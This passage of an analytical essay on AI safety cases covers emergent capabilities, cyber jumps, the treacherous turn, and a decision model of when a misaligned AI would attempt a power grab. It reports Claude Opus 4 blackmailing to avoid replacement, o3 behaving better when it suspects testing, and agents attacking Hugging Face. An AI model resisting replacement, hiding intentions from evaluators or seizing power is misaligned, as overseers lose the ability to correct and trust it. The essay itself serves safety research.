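Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this criticism. On six of the tests, they found that small models assigned more probability to the right answers as they got larger, while their scores stayed near chance. But they couldn't predict from this how large a model would have to be before its scores rose.

Wei defended the stricter scoring in a later essay, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argued that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that a near miss such as 37 doesn't help them. He agreed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict the strict one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. On one test, transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, even the curve for the smooth measure bent sharply.

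Wei seems right about which measure matters for a safety case, because a complete break-in harms a hospital, while nine-tenths of one may do no harm. Shah and colleagues concede that people may be choosing the smooth measure after they have seen the jump. The critics' point is still useful to a developer that chooses its measure in advance. Such a developer could have used the first three rows of the table to forecast 90% accuracy per token two models later, and so a score of 35%. But a small error in the per-token forecast leads to a larger error in the score. If the true accuracy turned out to be 87% or 93%, the score would be 25% or 48%.

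### The part played by chance

Scoring doesn't explain every jump. A seed determines the random numbers a training run starts from, and different seeds can produce models with different abilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used hundreds of seeds to train small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could do it and one that mostly couldn't. The two groups remained under a smooth measure. Models below a certain size never succeeded, but above that size the share of successful runs grew gradually.

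A similar split appeared among 80 copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5, that had each been partly reset and retrained. With a suitable mixture of training data, some copies scored almost nothing on a multiple-choice exam because they couldn't follow its format. The rest scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing.

A capability can appear suddenly even when the underlying trend is smooth. The average over many training runs may change gradually, but a developer usually trains its largest model only once. Suppose that four successive models have a 5%, 15%, 30% and 50% chance of learning to break out of a sealed environment. There is a 57% chance that none of the first three learns to do so. The developer would then have seen three models in a row without the skill, and the fourth would still have a 50% chance of having it.

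*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when abilities appear during a training run. The study used copies of the Pythia models saved during training, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. Some of the smaller models never learned it. All the models of the two largest sizes did, but at different points in training. The ability appeared abruptly, typically between two copies saved 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps.

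The researchers traced these changes to attention patterns, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token as it produces the next one. When they copied the patterns of 16 components from the later version into the earlier one, the earlier version gained most of the ability. A developer might therefore get some warning by watching for such patterns during training.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tests whether changes inside a model can predict when it will gain an ability, using 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds. A component that attends to the previous token forms before a model learns to continue repeated patterns, and the order in which the models formed this component almost perfectly predicted the order in which they gained the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977). The warning typically came 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of training.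 But in an artificial language designed to fool the method, the same sign gave false alarms in all ten runs where the ability couldn't develop. A stricter rule that combined more than one part of the mechanism gave no false alarms.

The method works only for a specific ability with a known precursor, and it has worked only in small models. To use it in a safety case about hacking, a developer would first have to find the precursor that forms inside a model before it learns to hack.

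### Broad scores and single tasks

Averages over many tests are much easier to predict than individual results. Shah and colleagues cite a study that predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using smaller models and a twentieth of the computing power. Another study predicted results on broad tests across a tenfold increase in computing power and was off by up to 20 points, a large error for a safety case. A third found a common factor, something like general competence, that rose smoothly as computing power grew 100,000-fold.

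*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamines the data behind the first of these results, looking at 46 tasks separately. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores jumped, fell, changed direction, fluctuated or showed no trend. Small differences in method also affected the trends. Scores on one common-sense test followed a clean trend in one set of experiments but rose and fell in another, partly because the two sets used different numbers of answer choices.

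Both findings can be true because a 60-point jump on one of 46 tasks raises the average by only 1.3 points. The broad scores support DeepMind's assumption about general capabilities. But if a safety case depends on the coding assistant being unable to break into other computers, the relevant result is its score on that one task rather than the average.

A developer can often predict a model's ability better from its loss, a measure of how well the model predicts text, than from its size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that loss corresponds closely to capability across different sizes and designs if the training data stay the same. However, companies often change their training data between models. The review also concludes that better scoring reduces irregular results but doesn't eliminate them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that experts still disagree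 about how unpredictable sudden jumps in capability are.

Shah and colleagues found few jumps from guessing to above 90%. Two of them were GPT-3's on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4's on a test that its creators had chosen because earlier models did unusually badly. Both followed an increase in computing power of roughly tenfold or more. Smaller increases would probably have revealed some intermediate results, which supports keeping steps small. The jumps are also a reason to worry about automated research, which could make every release a larger step than these were.

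### New abilities in deployed models

A model can also become more capable after its release if people find better ways to draw out abilities it already has, for instance by giving it better instructions or tools. This is called elicitation. Language models became much better at adding large numbers when people told them to work step by step. Wei and colleagues found that a similar technique helped with word problems only in models of around 100 billion parameters or more, so someone who tried it on a small model might have concluded it was useless.

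Shah and colleagues worry most about techniques that outsiders discover and that need only ordinary access to a model. Suppose a user of the coding assistant publishes instructions on Monday that raise the assistant's success rate at breaking into test systems from 5% to 40%. By Tuesday, thousands of people have a more dangerous assistant than the one the company tested. The company hasn't taken a deployment step, so no review has taken place, and its six-month safety record comes from before users knew the technique.

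A safety case can allow for expected gains from better instructions, as the one by Buhl and colleagues does, but that allowance is a forecast. The company can still block the instructions or withdraw the model if it notices in time.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model was much better than earlier models at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations, so they could secure their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one scale and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

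These tests mostly measure exploitation. The evidence about finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 major organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited software, tried Mythos Preview, and it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

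A seven-month jump ahead of trend is very small by AI Impacts' standards, but it matters to a company that releases models often. If one model is on trend and the next, released six months later, is seven months ahead of trend, the company gets 13 months of progress in one release.

The case also tests DeepMind's three limits on surprises, which must not be too large, too frequent or too general. Mythos Preview seems to stay within the limit on size. No model had ever completed the UK AI Security Institute's 32-stage simulated attack on a computer network. According to *That Mythos moment*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 stages. That is a jump from "never" to "sometimes", which DeepMind considers tolerable. But DeepMind's reasoning assumes that failure has serious consequences. At that rate, an attacker who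 can start again after failing has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The chance would probably be lower against a real network, because the simulated one was weakly defended and had nobody watching for intruders.

It is harder to judge how often such jumps happen. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes an earlier Anthropic model, released in February, as a notable jump too. Two surprises in two months would be hard to treat as occasional emergencies. The institute also reports a British government assessment that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every four months, rather than every eight as before. If so, the models may have been following a steeper trend, and the old forecast was out of date. The AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* is consistent with either a sudden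 jump or a steeper trend, since it calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

Whether the gain was also general is disputed. *Claude Mythos #3*, by thezvi, reports a calculation by the writer Ramez Naam that Mythos Preview broke Anthropic's own trend in general ability but not the industry's, because Anthropic had moved from well behind OpenAI to slightly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the comparison was meaningful. If Naam is right, general ability jumped only relative to Anthropic's earlier models, which its staff had watched at work and which a safety case for the next model would cite.

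Even a narrow gain can be dangerous if it supplies the one ability an attacker lacked. An attacker has to find a flaw and then exploit it. Epoch AI judged that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, so exploitation may have been the main obstacle, and Mythos Preview improved most at exploitation. A developer would need to know which of a model's weaknesses is preventing harm before treating a narrow gain as reassuring.

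In this case, Anthropic discovered the jump before general release and restricted access, as a supporter of incremental deployment would hope. But tests of an early internal version of the model could have misled the company. That version performed about as well as GPT-5.5, and the version Anthropic later gave to its partners was much stronger.

### Mathematics and the pace of progress in 2026

AI systems also solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026. A problem counts as solved only when the solution is complete, so the number of solved problems can stay at zero for years and then rise quickly while the underlying skill improves steadily. The solutions alone therefore don't show that mathematical ability jumped.

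An unreliable system can achieve a lot when people can check its work. If a system has a 1% chance of finding a proof, 300 independent attempts give it a 95% chance of finding at least one, and the failures use up only computing power. Someone who tested it on 20 attempts would probably see it fail every time. For work like this, DeepMind's distinction between doing something sometimes and doing it reliably offers little protection.

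AI progress may also have sped up overall. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts results from many tests on a single scale. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year on that scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. He thought the main cause was AI's growing ability to build its successors, and he called for slower progress.

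A faster trend and a single jump can look the same at first. If the pace of progress doubled at the beginning of July, the best models would be five months ahead of the old trend by the beginning of December, about where a single jump worth five months of progress would have put them. A year later, they would be 17 months ahead if the pace had stayed doubled, but still only five months ahead if there had been a single jump.

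Faster progress can fit DeepMind's continuity assumption, but it affects every ability at once. A developer that mistakes faster progress for a single jump might widen its safety margin once and carry on as before, when it would instead need to test more often or keep widening the margin.

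## Situations that cannot be approached gradually

A system whose abilities grow exactly on trend can still reach a situation unlike any in its record. A bank clerk who has handled small sums honestly for years may one day find herself alone with an open vault. Her abilities and character have not suddenly changed, but her record comes entirely from days when stealing would have failed. Similarly, a single additional permission could give an AI system its first chance to misbehave successfully.

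### The treacherous turn

The usual name for this problem, the treacherous turn, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he imagines decades in which companies put AI into cars, robots and weapons. Occasionally a driverless truck crashes or a drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame the AI's poor judgement, developers build smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude, with good data, that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a sealed environment, find that it behaves better as it gets smarter, and let it out. But the AI was cooperating only because it was weak, and once it is strong enough, it pursues its own goals without warning.

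Longer testing would not help. Suppose that of 100 AI systems a developer might build, 80 would be trustworthy with any amount of power, and 20 would misbehave as soon as they expected to succeed. Until then, all 100 would have clean records. The chance that the developer has built one of the 20 therefore stays at 20%, whether the record covers a thousand conversations or a billion. The rule of three does not apply here, because it assumes that the chance of failure is the same at every use.

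The AI need not have deceived anyone. In one of Bostrom's variants, its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy. At first the best way to do this is to give helpful answers and earn money, so it does. Then it becomes clever enough to realise that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Until then it has nothing to hide, and an honest answer about its goal would sound fine.

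Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicted a related break, the "sharp left turn", in which some AI begins to apply its abilities far outside its training, in fields such as physics and bioengineering, but its good behaviour does not carry over. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured hunger and sexual desire in our ancestors because these usually led to more descendants. When people became able to reason about reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their overriding aim, and they invented condoms so that they could have sex without conceiving.

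Soares expects something similar from AI because many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately. Those lessons make a system more competent whatever its goals are, but nothing comparable moves those goals towards the ones its developers intended. A developer could train a model to accept being switched off in many simulated games, and that training could still fail once the model understood why staying on would be useful.

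### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". He wrote that they can learn a lot from weaker systems, but once they run an AI that could kill everyone, they can't learn from a large enough mistake. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares describe this as a gap between Before, when developers survive their failures, and After, when they don't. An online supplement to the book gives the analogy of testing your colleague Bob as a country's dictator by making him mock dictator of a town, which is a poor test because the townspeople can still beat him up.

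Having only one try with AI is worrying only if failure is fairly likely or safer situations can't teach developers enough. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, since they couldn't learn from the mistake if the water contained a deadly poison. They drink anyway because poison is very unlikely. People also landed on the moon at the first attempt, after learning enough from safer work.

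Carlsmith also distinguishes four ways in which AI could become able to disempower humanity:

- One AI agent could do it alone.
- Several agents could do it by coordinating.
- Several agents could do it without coordinating, if they all sought power within a short period.
- Several agents could do it in the same way over a long period.

He thinks people should try to prevent the first case by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single AI. But that defence will probably rely on other AI systems, which makes the second case harder to avoid. The third is even harder to avoid, because cutting off communication between the agents would not prevent it. The fourth gives people more time to notice one agent's behaviour and correct it. A company's safety case for its own next release would probably cover only the first, because the danger in the others depends partly on what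 other companies' systems do.

In many safety cases today, the developer argues that the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Once a model is able to cause one, the developer has to argue instead that it won't try. A clean record from before the model had that ability does little to support this new argument, however long the record is.

### When a system would act

People who agree that this gap exists still disagree about what will happen before anyone reaches it. A simple decision model helps to explain why. Suppose an AI wants something its developers would refuse. It can try to take it, or it can go on behaving well, which is worth zero to it. Success is worth G, and getting caught costs C. If the chance of success is *p*, trying is worth *p*G − (1 − *p*)C, so the AI tries once

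*p* > C/(C + G).

| Cost of getting caught (C) | Gain from success (G) | Tries once *p* passes | Chance that a first attempt at that point fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 9 | 9 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 90% |

Suppose *p* rises from zero by one percentage point a month, with no jump in capability. The cautious system in the first row behaves perfectly for seven and a half years, then makes an attempt that will probably succeed. The reckless system in the last row starts making attempts after ten months, and most of its early ones fail where people can see them.

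A warning shot is a visible failure, short of catastrophe, that reveals a danger in time to respond. People who expect warning shots in effect predict that some dangerous systems will resemble the last row, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect the most dangerous ones to resemble the first row. They argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet. They think any clear disaster will come from a much less capable system, and that people may draw the wrong lesson from it.

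A developer's response to a warning can also move a system from one row to another. Suppose the company catches the reckless system and penalises what it did, which raises C from 1 to 9. The system's goal stays the same, but it now waits until its chance of success passes 50%. Its visible failures stop, as they would if the company had changed its goal. To tell these cases apart, the company would need evidence about the system's reasons as well as its conduct.

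The threshold also depends on what the system expects if it waits. Suppose the cautious system believes its developers will soon train its goals away, a loss it values at 5. It then acts once its chance of success passes 40%, because it has less to lose. A reckless system may instead wait longer if it cares about its successors. If the next model will share its goals and have a 95% chance of success, it should wait until its own chance reaches 95%. If the next model has only an even chance of sharing its goals, the threshold drops to about 53%. Bostrom imagined an AI that didn't mind being switched off, since it expected its programmers to give the next one similar goals.

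### Many copies and misjudged odds

A company usually runs many copies of a model, which gives it more chances to catch one misbehaving. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, argues in the discussion under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that even if every copy judges its chances correctly, some of those that act may get caught. If ten copies each make an independent attempt with a 90% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one fails, but by then several others will probably have succeeded.

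Copies that overestimate their chances would be more useful. Suppose the true chance of success is 1%, but one copy in 1,000 believes it is above 90%. Out of 10,000 copies, about ten try, and there is a 90% chance that all ten fail, which would be an excellent warning. If the true chance is 20%, the chance that all ten fail drops to 11%. The developer therefore benefits from such mistakes only if they happen early, while the true chance is low, or if the developer stops every copy after the first failure. The calculation also assumes that the copies make mistakes independently, but copies with the same training may misjudge the same situation in the same way. In that case, 10,000 copies might give no more warning than one.

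Mutineers on a ship may stay quiet for months while resentment spreads gradually, so the captain gets no warning before the mutiny. An AI could also revolt without warning if it learned to hide its intentions and judge its odds before it became able to succeed. If it learned those skills later, it would probably make a mistake that exposed it first.

A developer might deliberately lead an AI to overestimate its chance of success. A commenter under Barak's post imagined an AI whose chance of success rises by one percentage point a day and which acts when it believes that chance has reached 23%. If its developer can make it believe the chance is five points higher than it is, it acts on day 18, when it has an 82% chance of failing. The commenter didn't know what the developer should do next, since a successfully repaired AI might look the same as one that had become more cautious.

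Staged opportunities could also deter an AI. Suppose 19 out of every 20 apparent opportunities are staged, the AI can't tell which, and acting on a staged one always gets it caught. An opportunity that looks 95% certain to succeed then has less than a 5% chance of success, which is too low even for the reckless system in the table. But this works only if the AI can't recognise the real one.

### What weaker systems can teach

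*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky, accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, and even that an AI catastrophe could look like an abrupt coup. But Christiano argues that developers can learn something about alignment beforehand, for example by studying deception in weaker systems before any system is good enough at it to be dangerous. He also argues that alignment doesn't have to transfer from low to high intelligence in one huge step, because developers keep training their models as intelligence gradually rises.

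Christiano also doubts that an AI could hide how capable it is. Developers constantly train models to do impressive things, which selects against any model that holds back. He argues that by the time an AI can design molecular machines, an earlier one will have done something slightly less impressive. This is a good reason to think that developers will know roughly what their models can do, but not that they will know why a model is behaving well. Knowing what a model can do helps them estimate *p* in the decision model, but not C or G. They could still use that estimate to keep *p* close to zero by limiting the AI's permissions and strengthening outside defences, which would leave even a reckless system with no reason to act.

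Rohin Shah expects warnings for a simpler reason. Some people deceive others long before they could take over the world, and he sees no reason why AI should be different. In an online debate, he gave estimates that were conditional on there being no discontinuity and on developers not having solved the problem yet. He put the chance of deception that does some minor damage at 95%, of a disaster that would be huge news at 60%, and of a failed attempt to take over the world at only 20%. His optimism about warnings therefore doesn't depend on seeing a failed takeover, but smaller deceptions are less like the event that developers need to prevent.

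Barak extends the comparison with Bob by saying that in reality there will be many Bobs, who start as interns and may eventually run a town, then a province. He thinks it very unlikely that all of them would hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. If developers fail, he expects them to have had "many shots and missed them all", with the harm growing each time. This pattern would be normal if dangerous systems varied widely in patience and skill.

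One critic in the same discussion described a situation that developers couldn't approach gradually. Suppose every scheming AI (one that pretends to share its developers' aims in order to gain power) can hide reliably once it passes a certain level of ability, and takeover becomes possible only well above that level. Researchers could then study schemers below the level where hiding becomes reliable, but their methods would have to work on those above it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI 2027 forecast, added that progress could be continuous and still too fast for a series of instructive failures. He doesn't expect one AI to take over its company's data centre and get caught before another succeeds at a larger takeover.

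Others hope that each generation of AI will help people handle the next. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who thinks Yudkowsky and Soares skip the most important period. MacAskill asks whether people can align a system slightly below human level, then whether they and that system can align the next one, and so on, rather than whether people can align a superintelligence. Incremental deployment relies on the same induction, but here the AI does part of the safety work. Each step needs a trustworthy AI helper, so a scheming system that passed its tests early on could weaken every later step.

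*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* similarly argues that developers don't need the methods that worked on GPT-3 to work on GPT-5.4, because they only have to handle the change from about GPT-5.2. A reader replied that danger might stay at zero for a long time and then rise steeply while ability grows at a constant rate. If today's systems are 50 units below the point where danger starts and gain one unit a month, four years of releases would look equally harmless. Risk in this example is continuous, but its slope changes suddenly.

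### Whether good character carries over

If a model has learned to be honest and considerate, it may stay that way when it gains power. One commenter under Barak's post compared this to a machine built in America, which usually works in Australia too. Christiano compares training to animal breeding. He thinks that if people had bred humans for friendliness, humans would probably be friendly across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the friendliest and smartest people kept running the process carefully, it might break down only far beyond present human abilities. He thinks breeding is a better analogy than natural selection because developers can shape training deliberately.

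*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* reviews the claim that alignment generalises further than capabilities, the reverse of what Soares predicts. The claim is somewhat intuitive, since a person can tell that a surgeon is being cruel without knowing how to operate. Likewise, a model might recognise a wrong act in a situation it has never handled. The review attributes part of the disagreement to how much each side expects people to supervise the AI, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. A commenter answered that developers gain experience with each generation and can add whatever is missing to the training data. The reviewer replied, admitting he was being uncharitable, that this amounted to expecting no sharp left turn because there hadn't been one yet.

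Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) proposes a way to support the optimistic view with evidence. A developer would first get an AI to follow instructions in situations where it couldn't succeed at going rogue, and make sure that it wasn't faking. The developer would then study how the AI's behaviour carries over from one kind of safe situation to another, until there was good reason to trust the final transfer to dangerous ones. Ruling out faking is essential because a faking AI would corrupt the evidence for the later steps. For early AGI, Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* instead accepts that a developer may build a misaligned model and gives priority to catching and correcting it. This approach suits clumsy or reckless systems much better than patient ones.

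### Evidence from recent models

Current models sometimes behave better when they think someone is testing them. In 2025, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. The model blackmailed someone in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs in which it stated that it was being tested. This suggests that the model's belief affected its behavior, though the runs may have differed in other ways that affected both.

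The same year, Barak co-wrote a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research that gives stronger evidence of cause. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the rate of these actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, and experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. A co-author, replying to Barak, warned that observed misbehaviour could eventually fall to zero and look like progress while the underlying problem remained.

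Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recognises almost all conventional tests. The two 2025 experiments show that the test situation itself can produce a clean test record without the model having any long-term plan, but neither shows a model waiting for a chance to seize power. A model may treat a test as fiction, or may have learned during training that tests call for careful answers.

The same evidence gives some support to those who expect early failures. These models misbehaved while people were watching and often wrote down their reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation and left investigators extensive evidence. Not all of today's systems are patient, then, but a developer that observes only the impatient ones can't tell how many patient ones there are.

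### Emergencies without a hidden motive

Carlsmith notes that a war or natural disaster might make power grabs more likely to succeed, so that several AIs would try at once without any agreement between them. In the decision model, a cautious system might have a 60% chance of success in peacetime and 95% in a war. It would go from behaving perfectly to attempting a power grab, even though its developer had changed nothing.

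Even AI systems that don't seek power could fail together in a crisis. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Christiano describes a few automated systems failing after a local shock and making the disturbance larger. This pushes other systems further from the conditions they were trained in, so they begin to fail too, and frightened people then make mistakes as well.

Ordinary use gives little evidence about such moments. Suppose a bank has used an AI to manage its lending for two years, and a financial crisis happens about once a decade. There is an 82% chance that no crisis occurred in those two years. In that case, the bank has no observations of how the AI behaves when other banks stop lending, though the AI may have handled a billion payments. Adding customers would not fill this gap, because it would only produce more payments in the same calm market.

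Gradual trials also can't fully test a first handover of authority that nobody can take back. Suppose a power company's AI recommends which districts to cut off when electricity runs short, and an engineer has to approve each decision. Out of 5,000 recommendations, the engineer refuses 100. The company can study those refusals to learn what would have happened if the AI had been in charge. It can also let the AI decide alone for an hour, then a day, with the engineer ready to step in. But the company can't learn from these trials what happens after the engineers have left and no one remembers how to do the job. Some decisions, such as whether to launch a retaliatory strike, can't be handed over even for a brief or partial trial.

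### What rehearsal can supply

Engineers in other fields have had to prepare for situations they couldn't fully test. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) gives three examples, none of which involves a deceptive machine. In one, NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers understood the physics and tested equipment on Earth, but they couldn't reproduce eleven months of weightlessness there.

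Engineers could correct mistakes on the Viking 1 lander by sending it new software by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, and it accidentally overwrote the data that the lander used to point its antenna at Earth. After that, the lander could not receive any more updates, including one to repair the damage. A developer that relies on rollback has the same weakness if a bad release can break the rollback system. One reader objected that NASA could have caught the fault by testing the update on a replica, which seems right. Such tests work well when people can copy the system and know which change they are about to make. They would have been much less likely to save Mars Observer, whose fault took months of flight to develop.

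France's Maginot Line, built against a German invasion, shows that a good rehearsal can also fail to help if leaders ignore its results. French planners expected the Ardennes forest to delay an attacker for at least three days, and probably a week, giving them time to move troops there. Some of their war games suggested that Germany might get through anyway, but the high command disregarded them. Germany attacked through the Ardennes in 1940, and France fell.

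Drills are probably most useful for testing the people and equipment around an AI. A company might believe it can cut off an agent's access in ten minutes, then find in a drill that it takes forty because only one employee has the necessary key. The power company could run its AI through simulated storms twice as severe as any on record and see which decisions become unstable. Both exercises test the detection and reversal premises under conditions that seldom occur in ordinary use.

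A simulation can't include an emergency that nobody has imagined, and its designers may leave out whatever makes a real one difficult. In a simulated bank run, for example, someone has to decide how quickly customers panic, and the AI's apparent safety may depend on that guess. Repeating the simulation won't correct a wrong assumption that every run shares. If the AI can tell that the emergency isn't real, the results are weaker evidence of what it would do in a real one.

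A developer can instead limit what the AI may do when conditions leave the range it has observed. The bank could block new loans whenever markets move further than at any time in the AI's record, and pass decisions to its staff. This protects against some unfamiliar situations without requiring anyone to predict them, but only if the bank can recognise that conditions have changed. The bank would also have to keep enough experienced staff, and accept that a sudden halt to lending could make a crisis worse. The power company has a harder problem, because during a shortage someone has to decide within minutes which districts lose electricity. Its engineers would need to make some of those decisions themselves in ordinary times, even when the AI was better at them, so that they could still make them in an emergency.

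## Thresholds in the world around the model

A deployment can also become dangerous while the model stays the same and handles only familiar tasks. This can happen when more copies are in use, when the copies are more closely connected, or when they become cheaper to run. A threshold effect is a large change in outcome caused by a small change in some quantity as it passes a critical value. For example, a disease dies out if each patient infects 0.9 other people on average, but it can spread through a whole country if each infects 1.1.

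### How failures spread

Suppose the coding assistant puts a bad edit into one customer's shared code, and the assistants at other companies copy it. Let R be the average number of further failures that each failure triggers directly. One initial failure leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

If R is above 1, the sum has no limit, and a cascade may continue until it runs out of systems to affect.

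| R | Expected total from one failure | Failures that trigger nothing further |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% |
| 1.1 | No limit | 33% |

The figures in the last column apply when each failure triggers others independently and at random. They change very little as R passes 1, so an engineer who looked at typical incidents would hardly notice the difference between an R of 0.9 and an R of 1.1.

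A pilot at R = 0.9 therefore looks reassuring. Suppose it has 20 initial failures. More than half of the cascades will probably stop after one or two failures, and there is about a 70% chance that none goes past 100. They all end without anyone stepping in, so the company may conclude that its system stops faults from spreading on its own. Then it connects more customers, and R rises to 1.1. Each initial failure now has an 18% chance of starting a cascade that spreads widely. Among 20,000 customers connected at random, such a cascade would reach about 3,500. With another 20 initial failures, at least one large cascade is almost certain.

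A company could estimate R by tracing which failures caused which, as epidemiologists trace contacts. If 20 initial failures led to 200 in all, then earlier failures caused 180 of the 200, and the estimate of R is 180/200, or 0.9. But the margin of error is about 0.13, so R could already be slightly above 1.

Below 1, the expected total is a continuous function of R, but its slope grows without limit as R approaches 1. Raising R by 0.01 adds 0.04 to the expected total when R is 0.5, about 1.1 when R is 0.9, and 50 when R is 0.98. The safe exploration theorems need a constant L that limits how fast safety can change, and no single L works for every R below 1.

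### What raises R

Suppose each assistant passes its work to six others, a fault that gets through has a 30% chance of causing a new failure, and people catch half of the faults on the way. Then R, the average number of new failures each failure causes, is 6 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.9. A seventh connection would raise R to 1.05, as would an increase from 30% to 35% in the chance that a fault causes a failure. If people caught only 40% of the faults, R would be 1.08. Each change would look small in a safety case, and all three tend to happen as deployment grows.

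When more companies use the same model, a fault in one system's output is more likely to get past the system that receives it, because the receiving system is more likely to run the same model and have the same blind spots. Buying the receiving system from a different developer helps less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their designs and developers differed.

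More connections between agents also create risks that tests of a single agent can't reveal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) divides the resulting failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents can also combine their abilities, as OpenAI's did in the attack on Hugging Face. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) considers whether general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. In that case, a developer could test every model thoroughly without testing the network, which would be the most capable system in use.

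In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) produced a threshold effect in the laboratory. They repeatedly paired language-model agents and rewarded them for choosing the same name for something, and the whole group settled on a shared convention. A minority that always used a different name could overturn the convention, but only once it reached a critical size. That size varied widely between models, so measuring it in one model would be little help in predicting it for another.

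People also check less as agents exchange more messages, because nobody has time to read them all. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared ways of organising agents. Errors grew 17.2-fold when the agents worked separately without checking one another, and 4.4-fold when a central agent coordinated them. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks working with and often attacking agents that had email accounts and could run commands. Unsafe practices sometimes passed from one agent to another.

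None of these experiments measured R in a commercial deployment. Connections can also lower R if they carry warnings as quickly as they carry faults. A company that adds a connection would have to show which effect is larger.

### The flash crash of May 2010

Automated systems have already set off a cascade in the American stock market. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

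At 2:32 that afternoon, when traders were already nervous, a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose price followed the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, which made the investor's program sell faster.

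The price fell about 3% in four minutes. As prices moved, many other firms' systems paused automatically, which removed buyers just when sellers needed them. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' values moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. By three o'clock most prices had recovered.

The investor had sold as many contracts in a single day once before in the previous year. That sale combined orders entered by hand with programs that took account of price and time, and it took more than five hours. The sale on 6 May took 20 minutes, and the investor had removed the checks that kept the earlier one from creating a feedback loop.

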